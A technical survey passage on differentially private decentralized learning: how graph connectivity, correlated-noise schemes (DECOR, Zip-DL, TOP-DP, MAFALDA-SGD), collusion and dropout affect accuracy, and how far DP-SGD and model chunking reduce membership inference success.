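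This study adds no privacy noise either. It also computes every gradient on a node's full dataset, which removes the noise from sampling batches, so it provides little evidence about how different graphs perform under noise. Each curve comes from a single graph and a single division of the data. Its contribution is a clearer account of what happens when nodes hold different data and some have more neighbours than others.

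### Private training with ten peers

*Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Consensus Algorithms* (Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok, 2023) reports the most direct test under DP-SGD. Each of ten peers held all the MNIST training images of one digit and trained a small convolutional network with private versions of three algorithms. DSGD is the plain method, DSGT adds gradient tracking to it, and in DiNNO each peer repeatedly solves a small optimization problem that penalizes disagreement with its neighbours.

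The study measured connectivity by the *normalized Fiedler value*. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix with each peer's neighbour count on the diagonal and −1 for every link. It is normalized by dividing by the number of peers, which gives 0 for a disconnected graph, about 0.04 for a ring of ten peers and 1 for a complete graph. The study covered ε = 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and training without noise, and averaged five runs. The table gives the accuracies at ε = 0.5, where central DP-SGD reached 90.8%.

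| Private algorithm | Complete graph (1) | About 0.7 | About 0.39 | About 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGD | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| DSGT | 85.4% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| DiNNO | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Differences in accuracy are no larger than the variation between runs from the complete graph down to a connectivity value of about 0.4. On the sparsest graphs, DSGD and DiNNO lost between four and eight points of accuracy, while gradient tracking lost about one. The paper therefore describes private gradient tracking as invariant to connectivity.

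At ε = 1, the best decentralized results were between two and three points below the 92.0% of central DP-SGD. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 image classes, gradient tracking came within six points of central DP-SGD at ε = 10. These gaps are less reliable than the comparison between graphs, because the central baseline was probably not tuned as well as it could have been. At ε = 10 on MNIST, gradient tracking beat central DP-SGD on two of the incomplete graphs, with 96.6% and 96.4% against 94.7%, although a trusted server with all the records should do better.

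The accuracy losses on sparse graphs came mostly from uneven data. On a graph with a value of 0.06 at ε = 0.5, plain DSGD reached 88.9% when every peer had an equal share of each digit and 80.6% when each had only one digit, although the noise requirement was the same. With even data, DSGD on this very sparse graph was within two points of central training and three points ahead of gradient tracking, which reached 85.8%. Gradient tracking is therefore most useful when the peers' data differ.

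Gradient tracking does not spread more noise on a sparse graph. Applying the earlier derivation to its two update equations shows that each term λ²/(1 − λ²) is multiplied by 2/(1 + λ)². This factor is close to 1/2 for slow patterns, where λ is near 1. The total for the 50-peer ring falls from 5.7η²σ² to 3.0η²σ², while the noise in the network mean stays the same.

### When a connectivity threshold applies

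The flat results with ten peers are compatible with a strong effect in larger networks, because longer rings can mix much more poorly. A ring of ten has a noise factor of 0.75 and a data factor of 13. In a ring of 50, the noise factor is about eight times larger and the data factor almost 700 times larger.

The threshold of 0.4 also does not apply to other network sizes. An incomplete graph of ten peers needs at least four neighbours per peer to reach it, and one of 50 peers would need at least 20. A large random graph with five neighbours per peer mixes well, but its Fiedler value is about 1, which is only 0.02 after division by 50. Anyone choosing a graph can instead calculate the noise factor from the eigenvalues of W. The data factor is also worth checking if the peers hold different kinds of records.

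Bayrooti and colleagues also ran a membership inference test to check for errors in the privacy guarantee. They trained 5,000 models with a blank image labelled "0" added to 300 digit images, and 5,000 without it, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻². The attacker used the final model's loss on the blank image. The 95% confidence lower bound on ε was 0.23 for central training and between 0.13 and 0.17 for the decentralized methods, well below the stated value of 1. This rules out a gross violation in the tested setting. The test can't show whether one graph leaks less than another, because it used only three peers and an attacker who never sees their messages.

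### What extra links buy

Peers on the torus send twice as many models per round as peers on the ring, and the noise factor falls from 5.7 to 0.46. A second gossip round on the ring uses the same extra communication but lowers the factor only to 2.75. Moving from five neighbours to 49 removes the last 0.28 of the noise factor but multiplies the traffic by almost ten. For peers that need noise for local DP, a sparse graph with fast mixing therefore gives most of the benefit of a dense one with a fraction of the traffic.

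Gradient tracking doubles the number of messages, so using it on a ring takes as much communication as plain DSGD on a torus. When the peers have similar data, the torus is the better choice, because tracking only lowers the ring's factor to 3.0. Tracking is more attractive when the peers have very different data and can't change the graph.

Peers can also average several times after each gradient step. In *Muffliato*, Cyffers and colleagues speed this up by combining each new average with the previous one. The number of rounds needed is then proportional to one over the square root of the spectral gap, instead of one over the gap. On the 50-peer ring, that is about 14 rounds instead of 190, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In their logistic regression tests with 2,000 and 4,000 peers, the method was about as accurate at each iteration as a trusted server using the same parameters.

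The best graph can change if the noise only has to protect against individual peers. For private averaging at a given average privacy loss, Cyffers and colleagues bound the error by the trusted server's error times k/√γ, where k is the largest number of neighbours and γ is the spectral gap. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this factor is about 28 for the 50-peer ring, 14 for the torus, 12 for the random graph with five neighbours and 49 for the complete graph. The complete graph, which is best under local DP, therefore has the largest factor here, at least when all peers exchange models in every round. If only one random pair exchanges models at a time, the complete graph's error approaches that of a trusted server.

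### Peers with many or few neighbours

So far, W has been doubly stochastic. If each peer instead gives equal weight to every model it holds, including its own, peers with more neighbours gain influence. Palmieri and colleagues show that a peer with k neighbours has a share of (k + 1)/(2E + n) in the common model, where E is the number of links and n is the number of peers. In their Barabási–Albert graph with 30 peers and 56 links, a hub with 18 neighbours has a share of 13.4% and a peer with two has 2.1%, whereas an equal share would be 3.3%.

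This uneven weighting also makes the noise cancel less. The variance of the noise in the common model is η²σ² times the sum of the squared shares, which is smallest when all shares are equal. In this graph, the hub's share alone raises the sum from 0.033 with equal shares to at least 0.044, so the noise cancels as if the network had fewer than 23 peers. In a star with 50 peers, equal neighbour weights give the hub a 34% share and make the noise variance about six times as large as it would be with equal shares.

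Metropolis–Hastings weights restore equal shares, but they can leave poorly connected peers with noisy models. With these weights on the star, the hub holds the exact network mean after each round, and the noise factor of 23 comes entirely from the outer peers. Bayrooti and colleagues saw a related effect in private training with DiNNO, where a poorly connected peer took longer to reach the network's average accuracy at ε = 1 than without noise.

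A node's influence also affects what the network learns. Palmieri and colleagues gave every node images of the digit 0 and only one node images of the digit 1. Compared with a complete graph, the network learned the 1s faster when the hub held them and more slowly when a node with two neighbours did. Under DP-SGD, a hub's noise would have more influence too, along with its data. A hub with few records would be especially harmful, because it needs the most noise and has the most influence.

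## Can correlated noise recover the lost accuracy?

Peers can recover most of the accuracy lost to local noise if each pair of neighbours shares a secret, which lets them add noise that hides each message but cancels in the average. Peers who trust nobody can recover some of the lost accuracy by later subtracting part of the noise they added.

### Noise that cancels between peers

Suppose peer A's gradient is 4 and peer B's is 6. They share a secret random number, r = 30, and each adds a little noise of its own. A sends 4 + 30 + 0.5 = 34.5, and B sends 6 − 30 − 1.1 = −25.1. Neither message reveals much by itself, but their average is 4.7, close to the true average of 5.

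An eavesdropper can cancel r by adding the two messages, so the small independent noises have to protect the average. If each has standard deviation 1 and one record changes A's gradient by at most 1, then μ = 0.71 for an eavesdropper who sees the sum. Without r, each peer would need noise with standard deviation 1.41 for the same protection, and the noise in the average would have standard deviation 1 instead of 0.71. With n peers, the reduction in noise approaches a factor of √n, which is the full gap between local DP and a trusted server.

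### Noise that cancels over time

A single peer can also correlate its noise from one step to the next. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial on this technique. Suppose the peer adds zₜ − 0.5zₜ₋₁ at step t, where each z is a fresh draw. Each step then cancels half of the previous step's draw. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise is about 5 times as large as a single draw, compared with 10 times for independent noise.

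However, later messages help an observer estimate the earlier noise. If a record takes part in only one step, 15% more noise makes up for this, and most of the gain remains. If the record takes part in every step and always pushes the model in the same direction, the peer needs twice as much noise and the gain disappears. Correlating noise over time therefore works best when a record is reused only after a long gap.

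### DECOR: shared seeds

DECOR, the method of Allouah and colleagues, cancels noise between neighbours:

1. Before training, each pair of neighbours exchanges a random seed in one encrypted round.
2. In every training round, each peer computes a gradient and clips it to length C.
3. For each link, both neighbours generate the same noise vector from their seed. One adds it and the other subtracts it. Its standard deviation is σ_cor.
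4. Each peer also adds independent noise with standard deviation σ_ind.
5. Each peer updates its model, sends it to its neighbours and averages as usual.

The guarantee is SecLDP, so it covers an eavesdropper who reads every message but doesn't know the seeds. Expressed in terms of μ, the bound for one round is

μ² ≤ 4C² · [ 1/(nσ_ind²) + (1 − 1/n)/(σ_ind² + aσ_cor²) ]

Here a is the graph's *algebraic connectivity*, another name for the Fiedler value. The first term is the privacy loss from revealing the average alone, as with a trusted server. The second is the extra privacy loss from revealing individual messages, and it shrinks as σ_cor grows. On a disconnected graph a is zero, so the shared noise doesn't help and the bound is the same as for local DP.

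A poorly connected graph needs much more shared noise. With 50 peers, the algebraic connectivity is 50 for a complete graph and about 0.016 for a ring. To bring μ² down to twice its trusted-server value, σ_cor must be about equal to σ_ind on the complete graph. On the ring, σ_cor must be 55 times σ_ind according to the bound, but only 13 times according to the exact calculation, which Allouah and colleagues also provide.

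The table compares methods at the same privacy level, μ = 1 per round, when one record can change a peer's gradient by at most 1. The last column uses the steady-state calculation from the previous section, with learning rate η.

| Method, 50 peers | Noise each peer adds | Noise in the mean gradient | One model's deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP, ring | 1 | 0.14 | 2.4η |
| DECOR, ring | 3.7 | 0.028 | 2.0η |
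| DECOR, complete graph | 1.4 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Trusted server | none | 0.020 | 0 |

On the ring, DECOR makes the messages noisier than local DP does, but the network mean has a fifth of the noise. An individual peer's model improves much less, because one averaging step doesn't fully cancel the noise and peers add new noise every round. When peers i and i+1 add +v and −v, one step removes eight ninths of the variance, leaving +v/3 at peer i−1 and −v/3 at peer i+2.

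Lowering the learning rate during training shrinks this remainder, and the convergence proof relies on that. For losses that satisfy a condition weaker than strong convexity, the lasting error is proportional to d ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²) on any connected graph, as it is with a trusted server. Poor connectivity only delays reaching this error, though the delay can be long. In the bound, the number of rounds before the leftover noise becomes minor grows as n⁶ on a ring. The actual delay is probably shorter, since the bound overstates the shared noise that a ring needs.

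In the tests with 16 users described earlier, DECOR trained the MNIST network on the ring to an accuracy less than one percentage point below the central baseline. However, the noise level in these tests was chosen to protect against an outside eavesdropper. Protecting against a curious neighbour takes more noise, because the neighbour knows some of the seeds and can subtract the noise they produce.

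Better privacy accounting can reduce the noise further. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) reran DECOR's code with a privacy calculation based on f-DP, the general framework that includes Gaussian DP. On logistic regression, this brought the loss closer to its minimum, mainly when ε was small.

### Zip-DL: different noise for each neighbour

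*Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024) introduces Zip-DL, in which peers don't need shared seeds. Each peer sends every neighbour a copy of its model with different noise added, and chooses the noise so that it cancels out across the network.

For example, a peer on a ring where every weight is 1/3 might draw the noise values 4, −3 and 2, the first two for its neighbours and the last for itself. It subtracts their average, 1, which leaves 3, −4 and 1. It then sends θ + 3 to one neighbour and θ − 4 to the other, and uses θ + 1 in its own average. All three copies enter averages with weight 1/3, so their noise adds up to zero.

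Zip-DL therefore adds no noise to the network mean, whereas a trusted server would add some. This helps accuracy but leaves the mean unprotected. Anyone who can average all the models recovers the peers' combined update exactly, so the method suits a network in which each peer sees only the messages it receives and nobody publishes the average.

The formal guarantee, pairwise network DP, is weak for neural networks. The proof assumes that adding Gaussian noise to a model makes its gradient Gaussian, centred on the noise-free gradient. This assumption holds for quadratic losses but not for neural networks in general. The bound also contains a factor that at least doubles every round and so exceeds a million after 20 rounds.

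The evidence for Zip-DL therefore comes mainly from attacks. Biswas and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 128 peers. Each peer had six neighbours and mostly only two classes of images. They compared Zip-DL with *Muffliato*, which adds independent noise. Muffliato averaged ten times after each gradient step, and both methods put the same amount of noise in each message.

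With noise a quarter as large as a typical gradient, Zip-DL reached 72% accuracy, about four points below training without noise. An attack that guesses which peer's dataset produced a model became 52 percentage points less successful. *Muffliato* did not reach 50% accuracy once its noise exceeded a sixteenth of a typical gradient. These results show that cancellation preserves accuracy at a given noise level, but they don't compare the methods at the same ε.

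### TOP-DP: reusing a neighbour's noise

An earlier method, from *Topology-aware Differential Privacy for Decentralized Image Classification* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), also relied on each peer's limited view. When peer i averages in a model from peer k, that model already contains noise. If peer j has no link to k, it can't subtract k's noise directly, so i can add less noise of its own before sending the averaged model to j.

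If i gives weight α to its own model and 1 − α to k's, and full protection requires noise σ, it adds only

σ · √(1 − (1 − α)²) = σ · √(2α − α²)

With α = 0.25, this is 66% of the full amount. For neighbours that do have a link to k, peer i uses another peer's model instead. If it can't find a suitable one, it adds the full noise.

Guo and colleagues tested TOP-DP with 30 peers on MNIST at a stated ε of 1. It was more accurate than four existing private methods, and its advantage grew as α decreased. On CIFAR-10, none of the four converged, while TOP-DP approached the accuracy of training without noise.

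However, the stated ε is not reliable because the proof is based on the noise in each message separately. Peer j may also receive traces of k's model through other peers or in later rounds and use them to remove some of that noise. The full matrix calculation described earlier would account for this.

The proof also assumes that gradually reducing the noise during training doesn't weaken privacy, on the grounds that gradients shrink. But the clipping threshold stays the same, so a single record can still have as large an effect as before. After ten reductions of 10%, the noise is at 35% of its initial level and μ per step has almost tripled. TOP-DP performed almost as well without the reductions, so the accuracy gain doesn't depend much on them.

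### MAFALDA-SGD: noise optimized over time

Bellet and colleagues used their matrix framework to design MAFALDA-SGD. Each peer correlates only its own noise over time, so the algorithm provides full local DP without requiring trust between peers.

A matrix C describes the correlation. If Z contains independent noise, the peers add C†Z to their gradients, where C† is the pseudo-inverse of C. The method chooses C to minimize

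sens(C)² · ‖R C†‖²

The sensitivity, sens(C), is the largest effect one record can have after multiplication by C, and it determines how much noise privacy requires. R describes how gossip averaging spreads the noise from every peer and round. The second factor is the total squared size of the noise that reaches all the models over all rounds. A noise pattern that cancels too aggressively makes the sensitivity large, while independent noise leaves too much noise in the models.

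An unrestricted C could also correlate noise between peers, but they would then have to share noise, which requires trust. C would also have nT rows and columns for n peers and T rounds, or more than three billion entries with 148 peers and 380 rounds. Bellet and colleagues therefore use the same T × T pattern for every peer, which has about 144,000 entries.

Preparing the optimization still takes time proportional to n³T + n²T³ and memory proportional to n²T². Doubling the length of a long run can therefore make preparation take eight times as long. Each step of the optimizer then takes time proportional to T³. Anyone who knows the gossip matrix and the order in which records take part can do this work before training. For long runs, restarting the correlation at intervals reduces the computation.

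The main experiment trained a neural network with one hidden layer to predict house prices from the 20,640 records of the Housing dataset. The peers were connected as in the Facebook graph of 148 people, and training used each record 20 times, once every 19 steps. At a fixed ε, MAFALDA-SGD lowered the test loss by 31% on average over the last 50 steps. It reached a test loss of 0.75 with half the ε.

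The baselines were private training with independent noise and AntiPGD, in which a peer subtracts all of its previous noise at the next step. AntiPGD did very badly, with a test loss that stayed above 6, because of its high sensitivity. Under the Housing schedule, full subtraction makes the sensitivity 52 times as large as with independent noise, so every draw has to grow by the same factor. Independent noise accumulated over all 380 steps is only about 19 times as large as one of its draws. AntiPGD therefore leaves more noise in the network mean, even though only its latest draw remains there.

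The second task was to recognize handwritten characters from FEMNIST, where each peer held data from a different group of ten writers. MAFALDA-SGD was more accurate than both baselines at every ε tested, on both the Facebook and Florentine families graphs. Its relative advantage was largest under strong privacy.

All these runs used records in a fixed cycle, so the comparison does not include the privacy that independent noise gains from random batches. With the Housing schedule, for example, choosing each record independently with probability 1/19 at every step would reduce μ from 1 to about 0.23 at the same noise level, by the approximation given earlier. Plain DP-SGD with random batches could therefore do as well as MAFALDA-SGD or better, especially under strong privacy. The experiments show only that correlated noise is better when the peers follow a fixed cycle.

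### What happens when peers collude

Collusion between peers doesn't weaken MAFALDA-SGD's privacy guarantee, because each peer's guarantee depends only on noise it generates itself. The other methods rely on other peers to keep some information secret.

In DECOR, colluders can subtract all the shared noise whose seeds they know. The guarantee therefore requires the graph to stay connected without the colluders. In a star, a curious hub breaks this condition by itself, because it knows every seed. In a ring, two colluders are enough, one on each side of a peer. With the noise from the table above, they raise μ for a single round from 1 to 5.

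On a better-connected graph, DECOR can tolerate large coalitions of colluding peers if the peers set their noise to protect against them. With q colluders among n peers, the error is proportional to 1/(n(n − q)) instead of 1/n², so it only doubles if half the peers collude.

Zip-DL protects a peer less well against its immediate neighbours. If all six neighbours of a peer combine the copies they received in one round, they can reduce the noise to a sixth of what each sees alone, whereas independent noise of the same size would fall only to about 41%. The noise doesn't cancel completely because some of it is in the peer's own copy, which is never sent.

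TOP-DP assumes that peers don't collude. If peer k tells peer j which model it sent, j can subtract that model. At α = 0.25, only 66% of the intended noise then remains, so μ for that message rises by about half. Smaller values of α improve accuracy but leave even less noise after collusion.

### What happens when peers drop out

A missing peer causes the most trouble in DECOR, because its neighbours have already added noise that only its message would cancel. If one peer on the 50-peer ring drops out for a round, the noise in the mean gradient rises from 0.028 to about 0.08. This is still below local DP's 0.14, but several absences could remove the advantage.

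Zip-DL draws new noise in every round for the neighbours that are present, so an absence matters only if a message is lost after the sender has chosen its noise. TOP-DP has an asynchronous version in which each peer exchanges models with one available neighbour at a time, never the same one twice in a row. With 10% of peers absent in each round, this version was more accurate than the other private methods, although its lead on ring, star, tree and mesh graphs was smaller than the synchronous version's.

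In MAFALDA-SGD, a peer that leaves can no longer subtract its earlier noise, so some of that noise stays in the network, while the other peers' noise still cancels as planned. A change in the graph makes the chosen noise pattern less effective but doesn't affect privacy, because the sensitivity depends only on the pattern and on when each record is used in training.

*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses drop-outs, but for computing an average instead of training a model. Each peer cancels its own noise over several messages, so it doesn't depend on a partner to cancel it. It also adds its private value gradually, which allows the temporary noise to be smaller, so a peer that leaves early leaves less noise behind.

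## How far does DP-SGD lower the success of membership inference?

In a 2026 test with 100 peers, DP-SGD cut membership inference from near-perfect success to about the level of guessing, but it also halved the model's accuracy. The noise was too weak for the formal guarantee to explain the attack's failure. A privacy budget ε limits the success of every possible attack, but the limit is strict only when ε is small. When an attack fails at a large ε, a better attack may still succeed.

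### The limit on any attack

Let S be a dataset that contains a given record and S′ the same dataset without it. An attacker sees the output of training and answers "member" or "non-member". Let E be the set of outputs that lead to the answer "member". The probability of E is the attack's TPR when the data are S and its FPR when the data are S′, so the definition of differential privacy gives the limit quoted earlier:

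TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also holds for the answer "non-member", with the two datasets swapped. The attacker gives that answer correctly with probability 1 − FPR and wrongly with probability 1 − TPR, so

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Solving for TPR gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ), and every attack must satisfy both. At an FPR of 1% and ε = 1, the first limit is 2.7% and the second is 64%, so no attack can find more than about 2.7% of members. At this FPR, the second limit is lower when ε is above 4.6, but it is at least 99%. At ε = 25, an attack could miss as few as one member in 73 billion and still satisfy both limits.

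The same two inequalities limit the attack's accuracy. With δ = 0 and equal numbers of members and non-members, no attack can be right more often than 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). The highest possible AUC is the same. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the accuracy bound to show how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε increases.

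| ε | Highest AUC, from ε alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.97% | 25% |
| 25 | almost 1 | almost 100% | 96% |

The last column assumes that the run satisfies Gaussian DP and that its ε is stated at δ = 10⁻⁵. Under these assumptions, ε = 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.67, and the best possible attack finds a quarter of the members instead of nearly all of them. At ε = 25, μ is about 4.1, and even this tighter limit guarantees almost no protection.

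The limits also imply that, ignoring δ, an attacker's answer of "member" multiplies the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If one candidate in 100 is a member, a person the attacker flags has at most a 2.7% chance of being a member at ε = 1 and at most a 97% chance at ε = 8.

### Why attacks can fail at a large ε

Developers often accept a large ε because a small one costs too much accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for centralized training on CIFAR-10 in which the best accuracy was 60% at an ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Attacks on models trained with such a large ε are often much less successful than that ε allows.

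Part of the reason is that ε alone overstates the risk, as the last column of the table shows, and part is that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Lowy and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who knows only a pool of 2n records from which the n training records were drawn at random. They define *practical membership privacy*, which limits this attacker in the way that differential privacy limits the stronger one. One striking example is the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and is more likely to pick those with a low loss. For some pools, a mechanism with ε = 7.5 has a practical parameter of only 0.1, so the weaker attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time.

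That protection depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Lowy and colleagues also construct an algorithm that limits the weaker attacker to a success rate of two thirds but does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

The protection DP-SGD gives also depends on the record. The worst case is a record whose gradient has length C at every step and always points the same way. Most records resemble others in the dataset, so the model soon fits them and their gradients shrink. If a record's gradient is never longer than a tenth of C, the μ that applies to it is roughly a tenth of the stated value. At ε = 25, that lowers the limit on TPR at 1% FPR from 96% to about 3%. A mislabelled or unusual record may keep a long gradient throughout training and not benefit in this way, and an average over all records hides the difference.

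A failed attack is therefore evidence only about that attack on those records. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that uses a model's internal parameters and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". More recently, Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that leaves out records with unusual scores during training, and proved that the filter doesn't change the guarantee. Existing attacks that plant an unusual image in the training data then find almost nothing, although ε is unchanged. Modi and colleagues accept that this could mean either that the filtered algorithm is more private or that the attacks miss some leakage.

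### A test with 100 peers

Tomassen's master's thesis, completed at Delft University of Technology in June 2026, measures the effect of DP-SGD on a network of 100 peers. The peers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Each peer had about 400 training images, or four for each of the 100 classes, and held out about 100 more as non-members.

The attackers were each peer's neighbours. Each neighbour followed the protocol, worked alone, used only the messages it received, and ran the simple loss attack on the model it received. The thesis reports the highest AUC among each peer's neighbours at the end of training, averaged over all peers. Accuracy is top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five classes the model ranks highest. Results are averages over five runs with different random seeds on a fixed graph.

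Without a defence, the attack's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on all eleven graphs, which ranged from a ring to a complete graph. Accuracy varied more, from about 42% on the star to 49% on the complete graph. The attack was so successful on every graph that the choice of graph could make little difference. A peer also sends its model right after training on its own data, before averaging can dilute what the model has memorized, and four images per class are easy to memorize.

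Tomassen then tested DP-SGD on an Erdős–Rényi graph with a link probability of 0.08, which gives each peer about eight neighbours. With a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a clipping threshold of 1, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.46 and accuracy from 48% to 23%. Doubling the link probability gave almost the same result.

The thesis doesn't report ε, though it says that the Opacus library tracked the privacy budget. Readers can't calculate ε either, because the thesis also omits the batch size and the number of rounds. The noise multiplier (σ = 0.5) still shows that the guarantee was weak. A single step on all 400 records gives μ = 2, or an ε of about 10, and four such steps give μ = 4. Smaller batches use less of the budget per step but need more steps. After a full training run, the guarantee would almost certainly allow a highly successful attack.

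The drop in AUC may come as much from poorer learning as from privacy noise. A model that fits its training images less closely leaks less about them, whatever the cause. Comparing DP-SGD with a model trained without it and stopped early at 23% accuracy would separate the two effects, but the thesis doesn't make that comparison. Touat and colleagues also found that DP-SGD lowered both attack success and accuracy, most clearly at ε below 25.

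### What an AUC below 0.5 means

An AUC of 0.46 means that members tended to have slightly higher losses than non-members. An attacker who knew this could flag high-loss records as members instead of low-loss ones and reach an AUC of 0.54, so an AUC of 0.46 isn't better protection than an AUC of 0.5.

Chance can easily produce an AUC of 0.46 for one peer. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the AUC of pure guessing varies by about 0.04 between samples. Most of that variation should cancel over 100 peers and five runs, so an average of 0.46 suggests a small systematic difference between the member and non-member images or a flaw in the measurement. Tomassen doesn't explain it. Similar values can occur without privacy noise. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Betmezoğlu, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, reports an AUC of 0.473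 for one attack on an undefended network trained on MNIST.

DP-SGD's AUC of 0.46 affects its place in Tomassen's ranking of defences. The ranking uses the score (1 − λ)u − λr, where u is accuracy, λ is the importance of privacy and r is 2 · AUC − 1, with negative values set to zero. DP-SGD therefore counts as having no leakage. At λ = 0.75 it scores 0.058 and comes first, ahead of ChunkDP, a combined defence described below, which scores about 0.03. If an AUC of 0.46 counted the same as 0.54, DP-SGD's score would drop to about zero and ChunkDP would be ahead.

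### Sending only part of the model

*Model chunking* reduces leakage without adding noise. A peer splits its parameters into chunks and sends each neighbour only some of them. The earlier system Shatter, from *Beyond Noise* (2024), also sends the chunks through *virtual nodes*, which are meant to hide the sending peer's identity.

In Tomassen's main version, a peer with k neighbours splits each layer's parameters into k blocks and sends each neighbour a different block, changing the assignment every round. The receiver averages the parameters it gets and keeps its own values for the rest. An attacker builds the model it tests for membership in the same way, so when the sender has many neighbours, most of that model's parameters are the attacker's own.

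| Graph | Accuracy, full model sent | AUC, full model sent | Accuracy, chunks sent | AUC, chunks sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 42.9% | 0.99 | 41.6% | 0.97 |
| Star | 42.5% | 0.98 | 27.4% | 0.99 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 46.4% | 0.98 | 44.1% | 0.87 |
| Random, 3 neighbours each | 48.1% | 0.98 | 44.5% | 0.88 |
| Random, 10 neighbours each | 48.2% | 0.97 | 46.2% | 0.67 |
| Random, 25 neighbours each | 49.1% | 0.97 | 46.6% | 0.62 |
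| Complete | 49.2% | 0.97 | 46.4% | 0.61 |

Chunking protects well against membership inference on dense graphs but barely at all on the ring, where each neighbour still receives half of the model. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so neighbours, and going from 25 to 99 lowers the AUC by only 0.01.

The star's average AUC combines very different values for the hub and the outer peers. The hub splits its model among 99 neighbours, and the AUC against it falls from 0.98 to 0.61. Each outer peer still sends its whole model to its only neighbour, and the AUC against it is almost 1. Accuracy collapses because each outer peer receives only about 1% of the hub's parameters per round. On the grid, the AUC is also lower for peers with more neighbours, falling from 0.96 for corner peers with two to 0.84 for interior peers with four.

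These figures assume an attacker who uses only the latest chunk. If a peer has eight neighbours and sends each a random chunk every round, a neighbour that stored every chunk would have seen about 93% of the parameters after 20 rounds, although some values would be out of date. Tomassen excludes this attacker, arguing that a system could hide the senders' identities, as Shatter aims to do. If all of a peer's neighbours colluded, they could combine their chunks into nearly its whole model after a single round.

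Chunking can also make a peer's own model leak more. Betmezoğlu attacked the peers' models after training, in a network of 16 peers with three neighbours each. The attack used ten shadow models to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. On CIFAR-10, when peers went through all their data each round, randomly chosen chunks raised the attack's AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowered test accuracy from 53% to 38%. Sending the chunks in a fixed rotation left both figures almost unchanged.

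The two theses can both be right because Tomassen's attacker has one incomplete message, while Betmezoğlu's can query the finished model. When a peer receives only part of its neighbours' models, its own model stays closer to its own data and memorizes more. Chunking may therefore protect the messages during training but increase the risk once a peer puts its model into use.

### ChunkDP and fixed chunking

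Tomassen's ChunkDP adds DP-SGD to chunking and gives more noise to the peers that chunking protects least. A peer with k neighbours uses a noise multiplier of σ₀/k. With σ₀ = 0.5, a peer with one neighbour uses 0.5 and a peer with eight uses about 0.06.

The alternative is fixed chunking, in which every peer splits its model into the same number of chunks and sends one randomly chosen chunk to all its neighbours. The table compares the defences on the random graph with about eight neighbours per peer.

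| Defence | Top-5 accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.97 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| A different chunk for each neighbour | 45% | 0.73 |
| Fixed chunking, 8 chunks | 47% | 0.70 |
| Fixed chunking, 128 chunks | 32% | 0.56 |
| ChunkDP, σ₀ = 0.5 | 30% | 0.53 |

ChunkDP recovers seven points of the accuracy lost to DP-SGD, but fixed chunking with 128 chunks gives a similar result without any noise. With only eight chunks, fixed chunking is slightly better on both measures than giving each neighbour a different chunk. It also resists collusion within a round better, since all neighbours receive the same chunk and gain nothing by pooling their messages.

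Tomassen ranked fixed chunking first when accuracy had the most weight, and ChunkDP narrowly first when privacy and accuracy had equal weight. On the denser graph, with about 16 neighbours per peer, fixed chunking ranked first in both cases. Tomassen concludes that adapting the defence to the graph doesn't automatically improve the trade-off.

It is also unclear how much of ChunkDP's effect comes from the noise. Tomassen varied σ₀ from 0.1 to 0.7 and the clipping threshold from 1 to 2. On the denser graph, the results clustered by clipping threshold, and changing the noise mostly moved them within a cluster. At σ₀ = 0.1, a peer with 16 neighbours has a noise multiplier of only 0.006. Clipping, which limits how strongly a peer can fit each record, may therefore explain much of the drop in both AUC and accuracy. The thesis doesn't report a run with clipping and no noise, which would settle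 the question.

Tomassen presents ChunkDP as a heuristic and leaves a formal guarantee to future work. Each peer's local guarantee would follow from its own noise multiplier but would be extremely weak for well-connected peers. At a noise multiplier of 0.06, one step on the full dataset gives μ = 16. A useful guarantee would require proving that chunking makes up for the missing noise, and the proof would need to rule out collusion and stored chunks.

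### From attacks to audits

An audit uses an attack to test a privacy claim. Rearranging the two limits gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR))

If an attack finds 30% of members at a 1% false positive rate, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A claim of ε = 1 would then be false, perhaps because of a bug or a wrong sampling assumption. Such an audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't prove it, because a stronger attack might raise the lower bound.

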